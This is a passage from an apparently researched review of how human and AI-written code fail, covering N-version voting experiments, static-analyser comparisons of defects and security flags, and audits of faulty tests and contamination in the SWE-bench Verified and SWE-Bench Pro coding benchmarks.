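Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that even some apparently different mistakes caused correlated failures between programs, because certain special inputs are hard to handle in several parts of the solution.

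Most of the agents' failures came from conditions 9 and 14, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct check uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty program gives the opposite result.

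This basic error in geometry probably caused the 419 shared failures. A program with the error can still pass 200 tests, because a condition needs only one suitable set of points. Misjudging one set of three points changes the result only if no other set meets the condition.

Some agents also had trouble with the angles in conditions 3 and 10. These conditions hold if an angle is less than π − ε or more than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. An angle can be measured clockwise or counterclockwise, and the two measurements add up to 2π. Suppose ε is 3 and the angle is 0.141591 radians. This is less than the limit of 0.141593, so the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.141594 and the limit is 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so the function treats them as equal and the condition does not hold.

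The specification's glossary allows measurement in either direction, although Ron and colleagues attribute this problem to an ambiguity in the specification. Programs that measured in the opposite direction from the oracle were following the specification, so some of their recorded failures may be false rejections.

Students and agents therefore both had trouble where the problem combines angles with six-digit comparison, but the two papers describe different defects there.

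The two papers also disagree about how much the specification was to blame. Knight and Leveson say none of the students' shared defects came from ambiguity or omissions in it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for the angle errors but hardly for the circle errors, since the specification states the circle condition clearly and the agents used the wrong geometry.

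In other experiments, the specification was a major cause of shared defects. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a German experiment with a reactor safety program in which 12 of the 104 defects came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the specification defects, so 10 of the 18 defects that remained came from the specification.

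Bishop also suggests that the launch problem itself inflates the overlap. Many of its steps give "true" if any of several values is true, so a wrong value has no effect unless all the others are false. All the programs receive the same input, so their hidden mistakes tend to show at the same time. Bishop estimates that this effect could raise coincident failures to ten or a hundred times the prediction for independent programs. It might account for much of the students' tenfold excess. It is less likely to explain why 18 agent programs failed on the same 419 inputs, a pattern that suggests they shared a defect.

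### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting with every group of three agent programs, and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three failed. The average group failed on 130.99 inputs per million, compared with 387.44 for the average single program, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million.

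Voting can help even when programs don't fail independently, because it removes every failure that only one program in the group has. The worst agent program raises the average failure rate of a single program by 218 per million. It shared only 419 of its 10,469 failures with other programs, and voting removed the remaining 10,050.

Voting helped much less on the 419 inputs where 18 programs failed. If a share *q* of the programs has the same defect, the chance that at least two programs in a random group of three have it is about 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Here *q* is 18/48, or 37.5%, so the chance is about 32%. These inputs contributed 157 failures per million to the average for single programs and 131 after voting. If more than half of the programs had shared the defect, voting would have increased the failures.

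*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) did the same calculation for the students' programs. The last row of the table is worked out from the pattern of shared failures described above.

| | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all programs | 698 | 37 | 19-fold |
| Students, without the worst program | 354 | 32 | 11-fold |
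| Agents, all programs | 387 | 131 | 3-fold |
| Agents, without the worst program | 173 | 123 | 1.4-fold |

(Littlewood and colleagues' averages for single programs are slightly lower than those from the original table.)

The average agent program failed less often than the average student program, but a group of three agent programs failed more than three times as often as a group of three student programs. The students' mistakes differed enough from one program to another that voting within a group removed most of them.

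It is hard to predict whether voting will help more or less as programs improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst student programs one at a time, the benefit of voting first fell and then rose well above its starting level. In data from a later NASA experiment, voting generally helped less when the programs were more reliable.

A team that wants a correct program may do better by choosing the right agent than by voting. All 11 admitted Codex programs were free of failures, compared with 68% of the voting groups. But the team would need good tests to identify that agent, and the 200 acceptance tests could not have identified it.

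### How far the comparison holds

The 1986 programmers were students, and most had less than a year of work experience outside their degree courses. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post on the two experiments, suggests that this explains the high human failure rate, because later studies with people found lower rates. The evidence is mixed. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson list a NASA study whose programs failed on about 6,000 inputs per million, more than eight times the students' rate, although the task was different. But Bishop reports about 0.05 defects per thousand lines in a later flight-control experiment with much more testing, compared with about 3 in the students' programs.

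Experience also didn't prevent shared mistakes. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience and a student with none wrote programs with defects that caused failures on the same inputs.

The selection of programs favoured the agents. Every student's program entered the main test, and the students could test and repair their work first. Agents whose programs failed the acceptance test had no chance to fix them, so the results left out the 30% of runs that went wrong. With another attempt, many of these agents would probably have delivered a working program, but those programs might have failed more often in the main test than the 48 that passed the first time. The students had advantages too, since they could ask questions and had weeks to finish.

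The two experiments also used different inputs and oracles. Knight and Leveson drew inputs to resemble what such a system would meet in real use, and their oracle had already run on several million test cases. Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly at random and wrote a new oracle in Python, which they checked with 82 tests. The same program could therefore have different failure rates in the two experiments, and the inputs alone could explain a gap as small as that between 702 and 387. The number of programs with no failures is somewhat less sensitive to these differences, but it still depends on how often the inputs reach the difficult cases.

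The specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training. This could have helped them write correct programs, but if the solutions used the wrong circle, several models could have learned the same mistake.

Finally, fewer than 48 models wrote the 48 agent programs. Each model could contribute up to three programs, one per language, and many of the models were close relatives from the same company. A model that gets the geometry wrong in Pascal is likely to get it wrong in Rust too, so part of the agents' heavy overlap may come from counting the same or closely related models several times. That doesn't explain all of it, because programs from different harnesses also overlapped. In 87 of the 158 cross-harness pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

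### Other problems and other models

A single geometry problem might be unusual. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran about 30 more tests on the rest.

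If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures. The observed overlap was about two standard deviations above the prediction on ordinary inputs and 3.4 above it on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

Nogueira and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. By that standard, 88% of single programs were correct, compared with 90% of voting groups of three and 91% of voting groups of five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

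| How the group of three was formed | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Combining different models helped most, but the strongest pair reached 97%, while the best model, GPT-OSS, which was part of that pair, reached 98% alone.

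Nogueira and colleagues removed problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, which makes partial failures more common than in ordinary work. Most of their models were also small or fairly old. They argue that memorised solutions don't explain the overlap, partly because a memorised solution would be correct and so wouldn't appear among the failures. This assumes the models memorised only correct solutions, but public code also contains wrong ones.

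In this experiment, as might be expected, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In its comparison of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

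The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether the answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether programs failed the same tests. A multiple-choice question also offers only a few wrong answers, and one may be especially plausible, so two models that are both wrong may choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce matching answers, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Nogueira and colleagues' result is more relevant to code, but it comes from weaker models than teams now use.

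*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied 67 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On coding tasks graded by running the programs, all the models tested failed together on 7.9% of tasks, so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could succeed on more than 92.1%. Some of those tasks may have had faulty tests, in which case the share that every model really got wrong is lower.

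Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared mistakes when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on judging whether statements were true. They read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy affected this share at least as much as the difference between the models did. The study used statements rather than programs, but the same formula applies to both, and it matters for choosing a reviewer as well as for voting.

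The last option is to pair a model with a person. Neither launch experiment can show how well this would work, because the students' and agents' programs never ran on the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues ran both kinds together on three contest problems, using human submissions written before language models were common and new programs from 14 models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. Combining programs could improve reliability, especially when the two came from different groups, but the benefit varied by problem and programming language. They conclude that model-written programs still have correlated failures but are an inexpensive new source of variety.

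## Which kinds of mistakes people and models make

In the launch experiments, students and agents struggled with the same geometry but introduced different defects. Researchers who want to see whether such differences hold in ordinary code have to examine far more functions than they could read or test, so they usually rely on static analysers, which are fast but imprecise.

### How an analyser flags suspect code

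A static analyser examines code without running it. It turns the text of a program into a tree that shows how the parts fit together, such as which statements belong to which loop, and searches the tree for patterns from a list of rules. Each match produces a flag with the name of the rule, the line and a short explanation. For example, Pylint, an analyser for Python, flags parameters that a function never uses, such as `day_first` if the function `parse_date(text, day_first)` ignores it.

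An analyser's flag on an unused parameter doesn't prove there is a defect. The programmer may have forgotten to handle dates with the month first, or the parameter may exist only because the rest of the program passes two values to every such function. Some rules enforce conventions that developers break on purpose. In Python, an underscore at the start of a name, as in `_internal_method()`, signals that outside code shouldn't use it, but the language allows such use and it is common in large projects. Analysers also miss defects because they check code against general rules, not against what the program is meant to do. Code that treats every fourth year as a leap year is valid Python and would normally pass without a flag.

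Each analyser has its own rules, so comparing languages requires common categories. Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) sorts defects by the kind of change that would repair them. Reading a variable before it has a value is an assignment defect, because the repair is to assign a value earlier. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered catalogue of weaknesses that attackers may be able to exploit. CWE-78, for example, is command injection. If the invoicing program deletes files by pasting a name typed by the user into an operating-system command, a user could type a file name followed by a second command, and the computer would run both commands.

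### The same functions from people and models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, used these methods on 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 open-source projects. They compared each function with versions that three models wrote from only its docstring (a short description of what it does) and its signature (its name and parameters). DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder covered all three languages. The third model, from OpenAI, was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

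*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had already reported the Python and Java results. The 2026 paper repeats those defect and security counts and adds C, so the two papers are one study and don't confirm each other.

| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: average lines | 12.8 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Python: functions with a defect flag | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
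| Python: functions with a security flag | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: average lines | 14.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Java: functions with a defect flag | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Java: functions with a security flag | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C: average lines | 26.4 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| C: functions with a defect flag | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| C: functions with a security flag | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

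The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and had fewer branches. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models left out parameter checks and code to handle errors and unusual cases. This is plausible, but nobody ran the functions, so the study can't show how often the shorter code was missing something and how often it did the same job in fewer lines.

The models' code was also more uniform than human code. Improta and colleagues measured how easily a simple statistical model could predict each next symbol in the code. Human code was the least predictable in all three languages when names and values were replaced by placeholders. With the names and values left in, the three models' functions still resembled one another more than they resembled human code. This is consistent with the shared failures in the launch experiment, although code can be similar in style without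 containing the same mistakes.

### Different defects, similar totals

Neither people nor models consistently had fewer defect flags. Qwen had the highest share of flagged functions in Python and the lowest in Java. Human Python code had 429,247 flags, while the three models averaged about 360,000. In Java, the human total was 202,129 and the models' average was about 176,000. These totals don't support Improta and colleagues' statement that the volume of defects is substantially higher for models in both languages.

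Because the models' functions were shorter, they had more flags per line, roughly 1.6 times as many as human code in Python and Java and 2.4 times as many in C. Comparing flags per line is fair only if the shorter functions did less. If both versions did the same job, flags per function is the better measure.

The kinds of flags differed more clearly. In human Python code, 47% of flags concerned the underscore convention, which developers often break deliberately. In human Java code, the most common flags were for functions with too many branches, objects created inside loops, and error handlers that catch every kind of error. These problems are typical of code that has grown over time.

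Models left parameters unused more often than people did. Human Python code had about 27,000 unused-parameter flags, compared with 33,000 for GPT-3.5, 112,000 for DeepSeek and 213,000 for Qwen. In C, people had about 17,000 and the models had 23,000 to 88,000. The models had to accept every parameter in the human signature, so an unused one may mean they left out a feature. In Java, the models also often left in print statements, which developers use while testing and normally remove.

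Some model outputs were empty or not valid code. These made up 15.5% of DeepSeek's Java outputs, compared with 0.1% of the human functions. An analyser finds little or nothing to flag in such outputs, so a model can look better on some measures because it failed to produce a function.

### Security weaknesses by language

In Python and Java, code from all three models had more security flags than human code. The biggest difference in Python was command injection, with 2,243 flags for human code and about 7,300 to 13,400 for model code, depending on the model. The overall Python totals understate the gap because about half of the human flags were for missing checks on unusual conditions, nearly all at the lowest severity level. Without that category, each model's code had two to three times as many security flags as human code.

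In Java, the models' code wrote sensitive information to log files more often than human code did, and anyone with access could read it there. DeepSeek's code had about 30,000 flags for this, compared with 3,700 for human code. It also contained passwords or keys more than six times as often as human code. Qwen was much closer to the human level, with 1,409 severe flags of all kinds compared with 889 for human code. GPT-3.5 had more than seven times the human number.

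C showed the opposite pattern for severe flags. Human code had 13,565, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Nearly all of the difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. An invented example shows how little code this takes:

```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, customer);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes, enough for seven characters and an end marker. The second copies in the customer's name without checking its length, so "Johnson" fits but "Robinson" overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker may be able to use this to take control of the program.

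Adjusting for function length removes most of the models' advantage in C. Human code had about 1.8 severe flags per thousand lines, gpt-oss had 1.5, Qwen 1.9 and DeepSeek 5.8. The human functions may have had more places where an overflow could occur. All three models also had more flags than people for command injection and for race conditions, a kind of concurrency bug.

### First drafts against published code

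Giving every model the same description and signature controls for differences between tasks, but people and models worked under very different conditions. A docstring is usually a note to other developers about what a function does, and those in Python and Java averaged only about 25 words. The human author knew the rest of the project, which the model could not see. Some tasks may therefore have been underspecified, so a missing check was not always the model's mistake.

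The human functions were also further along in development. They came from published projects, and the Python and Java functions came from a collection that favoured popular projects. Many had probably been used and repaired for years, which would have removed some defects while adding complexity. The models produced one draft and could not run, test or revise it.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 wrote its functions in April 2023, and none of the models worked as coding agents. Results can change with the model. When Improta and colleagues had gpt-oss write 1,000 of the Python functions, its code had more defect flags than GPT-3.5's but fewer functions with security flags. The study therefore describes how these models wrote isolated functions, and is weaker evidence about agents that can read a whole project and run its tests.

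Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on CQBench, a benchmark they built from the same data. On each of its 27,346 tasks, at least two of the older models had three or more flags each and shared at least one type of flag. Opus 4.8 made one attempt at each of 600 tasks, 200 per language.

| Share of the 600 tasks with | Human | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python: a defect flag | 62.0% | 63.0% |
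| Python: a security flag | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java: a defect flag | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Java: a security flag | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C: a defect flag | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| C: a security flag | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Opus 4.8 wrote functions nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. Over all 600 tasks, its code had 933 defect flags and the human code had 947. Much of the difference between the older models and people had therefore disappeared. The clearest remaining difference was security in Python, where 7.5% of Opus 4.8's functions had a severe flag, compared with 1.5% of the human ones.

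These percentages count flags, not confirmed defects, and the tasks were chosen because they tended to produce flags, so the percentages aren't general error rates. Choosing tasks this way raised the share of human Java functions with a security flag from 3.0% in the full collection to 12.5% in the CQBench tasks. For human C functions, the share rose from 8.9% to 40.0%.

The way the tasks were selected may also make the model look worse than it is compared with people. The tasks were chosen because earlier models had done badly on them, whereas the human versions didn't need to have any flags. A new model with some of the same habits would do worse on these tasks than on a random sample. On 63% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 had a flag of the same type that had put the task in the benchmark.

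### Mistakes that stop a program

Compiler errors and crashes are firmer evidence of mistakes than analyser warnings, because the program has definitely failed. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 failed programs that seven models wrote in C++, Java, C and Rust for programming contests. About 53,000 didn't compile, and the rest crashed or stopped with an error on at least one test.

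In C++, 57% of the compile errors came from missing imports, which means that the program used something from a library without loading the library. GPT-4.1-mini wrote this example:

```cpp
#include <iostream>
#include <bitset>
int main() {
    uint32_t a, b;
}
```

The program didn't compile because it used `uint32_t`, a type for 32-bit whole numbers, without the line `#include <cstdint>`, which it needs to use that type reliably. In Java and Rust, the most common compile error was a type mismatch, such as using an ordinary number where the code required a special type for very large numbers.

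Reviewers rarely need to look for mistakes that stop code from compiling, because the compiler reports them. An agent that can run the compiler can often fix them before anyone else sees the code. People make these mistakes too, and the PSP logs contain many syntax errors. One newer model, gpt-oss-120b, made far fewer of them than the other models. It had 102 compile errors in C++, only one of them a missing import, while the other six models had between 347 and 2,486 each.

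Programs often still had other errors after the models fixed the reported one. After feedback, the models removed about 80% of missing-import errors, but only 12% of the affected programs then passed every test.

Among programs that compiled, the most common failure in C++, C and Java was reading or writing outside the bounds of a list or other block of memory. In Rust it was numeric overflow, in which a result is too large for the space available. Overflow caused 44% of failures in Rust and about 4% to 5% in the other languages. Rust's test mode stops the program when a number overflows, whereas C, C++ and Java usually carry on with a wrong value, so these figures don't show that models make the mistake mainly in Rust.

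The study has no human programs for comparison. A model sorted the errors into types, and its labels matched human labels in 81% to 91% of a sample. The study also leaves out programs that ran normally but gave the wrong answer, which reviewers most need to catch because neither the compiler nor a crash reveals them.

### Mistakes that developers noticed

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, looked for problems that developers had blamed on AI. They found 230 changes on GitHub that repaired such problems and 453 exchanges with ChatGPT in which the model made a visible mistake. They also interviewed 20 people who program with AI. From these sources they listed 87 types of problem in eight groups. Wrong behaviour made up 39% of the cases, errors in building or compiling about 25%, and code that was hard to maintain 12%. The other groups included problems with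 tests, documentation and speed.

Many of the examples looked reasonable until somebody checked a fact outside the code. In one, GitHub Copilot updated a program to a newer version of a security library. The program also needed the new version's checksum, a string of characters for verifying the download. Copilot invented one, so the program would have downloaded the right library and then rejected it. In another, Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`. Both functions existed, so an automatic check for missing functions would not have caught the mistake. In a note on the fix, the developer also blamed poor reviewing.

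Other mistakes appeared only after several requests. One developer asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a program, and it did so correctly. When the developer then asked it to extend the program to more types of data, the new version no longer had the feature. A reviewer who read only the code for the new data types would miss this.

Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of an unsuitable overall method in the conversations but only 7 in the repairs on GitHub, probably because developers reject such code before it enters a project. A list based only on repairs would therefore understate how often models choose the wrong method. Using only conversations would overstate how often those mistakes reach users.

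The counts can't show how common each problem is in AI-generated code. Most of the conversations were chosen because ChatGPT had apologised in them, and mistakes that nobody noticed are missing. When two people independently labelled the same repair, their labels matched exactly only 40% of the time, though they later settled their differences. The study also doesn't include a matching set of human mistakes.

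Eight of the 20 people interviewed thought that many AI faults resembled human ones, but nearly all had also seen faults they thought were specific to AI. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that helps to explain this. Its participants found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten cases the hardest to diagnose, and these were also the bugs most like a developer's own. An invented function is easier to spot. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to miss the mistakes that people and models have in common.

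### What to look for in each kind of code

Code from a model should go through the compiler, tests and an analyser first, so that the reviewer doesn't spend time on missing imports. The reviewer can then check that the function uses each of its parameters and handles empty, missing or badly formed input. Checksums, web addresses and other values that the model couldn't have worked out from the project need checking against their source. Even when a called function exists, the reviewer needs to check that it is the right one. After a revision, the reviewer should test the features from earlier requests as well as the new one.

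Security checks depend on the language. In Python, the priority is any command that includes user input. In Java, it is hardcoded passwords, sensitive information in logs and leftover debugging statements. Both human-written and model-generated C need checks for memory errors, and model-generated C also needs checks for race conditions and command injection.

In human code, the study of paired functions suggests checking long functions with many branches, error handlers that hide unexpected problems and, in C, copies that may not fit in the available memory. Fixes by people new to the files also deserve a closer look, because many of the wrong operating-system fixes came from people unfamiliar with the code.

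Reviewers shouldn't skip short, simple functions. In human Java code, the correlation between the number of branches and the number of defect flags was 0.49, but it fell to 0.13 once Improta and colleagues adjusted for function length. Complicated functions had more flags mainly because they were longer. No complexity measure predicted security flags well in any language.

People and models can both misunderstand the task, and an analyser can't find these mistakes. A reviewer can look for them by working out the right answers from the problem statement before reading the code. For the date function, the reviewer would decide what should happen with 29/02/2100 before looking at how the program handles leap years.

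## How faulty problem statements and tests distort error rates

Faulty problem statements and tests are common in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Their published error rates can therefore include correct solutions that were rejected and leave out incorrect solutions that passed.

### From a user's report to a graded task

The original SWE-bench takes both its problem statements and its hidden tests from past fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. This requires little new writing, but nobody designed the tests to match the problem statements.

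OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function had an option called `copy` that did nothing, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could reasonably make the option work or remove it. The maintainers instead decided to warn anyone who used it that it would be removed in a later version. The hidden test passes only if the program shows their exact two-sentence warning, including the version numbers. They had settled the wording in a discussion that the model doesn't see.

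The report served its original purpose because the maintainers could discuss what to do about it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) points out that reports and fixes in open-source projects often result from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Developers also write tests to check the change they have just made, so the tests don't need to allow for every other correct solution.

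In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its problem statement was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe rating on each scale and discarded every task with a 2 or 3 on either scale or with another major fault. By this strict rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified problem statements and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

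The screening lowered the measured error rate. GPT-4o, in the best harness tested, failed 84% of the original tasks but 66.8% of those in Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were nearly impossible to pass.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

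By February 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether model errors caused the remaining failures, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for features that the problem statement didn't mention. The other seven had various faults.

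The task pylint-4551 has tests of the first type. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignored the type hints that programmers add to their code. A user wanted the diagram for a parameter written as `a: str = None` to show `a : String`. The hidden tests start by loading three functions:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

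The developer who wrote the original fix created `get_annotation`, which the problem statement doesn't mention. As with the invented `split_slashes` function, a correct solution without that function fails, because Python stops with an error at this line and runs none of the tests in the file.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover too much. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, but `nthroot_mod(289, 5, 17)` didn't return 0.

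The problem statement contains only this report, but the original change also resolved two others and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three reports, so a programmer who fixes exactly what the user described can still fail. The programmer might also need to handle a case such as *x*² and 4 leaving the same remainder when divided by 15, where the answers are 2, 7, 8 and 13. OpenAI's models often fixed the reported error correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

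The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. The true share may be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

If no solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model with 80.9% would have solved nearly every sound task. Other estimates of the limit are higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors. *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Latent Space's interview with two OpenAI researchers, reports that the original SWE-bench team put the limit at 87% to 95%. The 83.6% figure also depends on faulty tasks being impossible to pass, but GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

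### Fixes remembered from training

One of those 31 tasks was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a framework for building websites, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1, information that came from its training data. Researchers call it contamination when a model has trained on a benchmark's tasks or their solutions.

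OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or problem statements word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the original fix's new rule for valid usernames. GPT-5 could see the fixes and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints.

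Contamination makes a model's error rate look lower than it would be on new work. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *BenchChecker*. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by giving it the start of distinctive pieces of the project's code and counting how often it completed them exactly. They then checked whether the fix for each task was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. They counted a task as probably seen if it met both conditions. The table shows the best public result for each model.

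| Model and release year | Failed, all 500 tasks | Failed, tasks probably not seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 77.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 28.2% | 35.6% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 21.2% | 25.3% |

Removing the tasks that a model had probably seen lowered GPT-4's success rate by 42.5% and Doubao-Seed's by 5.2%, relative to their original scores. On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, the success rates of the ten best submissions fell by at least 20%, but at most 25 tasks of that length remained. Doubao-Seed solved 9 of 25 (36%), compared with 19 of the original 42 (45%), and two more successes would have raised its rate to 44%.

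The comparison assumes that the two sets of tasks are equally hard. Most of the fixes are older than the newer models' training data, so a task usually counted as unseen because developers had since removed or rewritten the fix. Code that developers keep rewriting may be harder to repair. A model may also have trained on an older copy that still contained the fix. The true effect could be smaller or larger than the table shows.

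Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all ten leading submissions failed, even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of these tasks, the models edited the wrong part of the code. Some companies now adjust for contamination themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens its results for signs of memorisation and leaves the suspect tasks out of its headline scores.

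### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Scale Labs says its experts added detail to underspecified reports instead of discarding them. The reference patches are also larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those 731 tasks. An automated filter used the problem statements, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, coding agents read each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

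OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. One is overly strict tests, which require details that the problem statement doesn't give, as in pylint-4551. Another is underspecified problem statements, which leave out whole requirements, as in sympy-18199. A third is misleading problem statements, which contradict the tests or point the programmer towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the problem statement specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a programmer who follows the statement fails the test.

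The fourth type, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete work pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a LessWrong forum post about an audit of 100 random tasks, names this as the most common fault. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The post also describes a task from the flipt project whose tests require a wrong answer. An operator called "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. The tests expect false because they come from a version containing a mistake that the original developers later corrected.

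The agents and engineers in OpenAI's audit mostly agreed on what was wrong. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the types of fault that the agents reported in 74% of cases. The largest difference concerned low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the same filter chose the tasks for both and the engineers could read its analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both totals of faulty tasks may be too low. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

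### What a score of 80.3% contains

A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound. Even if the model solved all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, which account for 7.7 points of its score.

More generally, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken, and a model passes a share *s* of the sound tasks and a share *t* of the broken ones, its score is

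*S* = (1 − *b*)*s* + *bt*

The audit gives *b* and the published score gives *S*, but many values of *s*, the figure that matters, are consistent with both. The value of *s* is highest if the model passed as few broken tasks as possible, and lowest if it passed all of them.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
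| Points of the score from those tasks | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Lowest possible error rate on sound tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Highest possible error rate on sound tasks | 27% | 30% |

The published error rate of 19.7% lies inside both ranges, so it could be too high or too low. It is too high if the model did worse on the broken tasks than on the sound ones, too low if the model did better on them, and right only if the model passed both kinds equally often.

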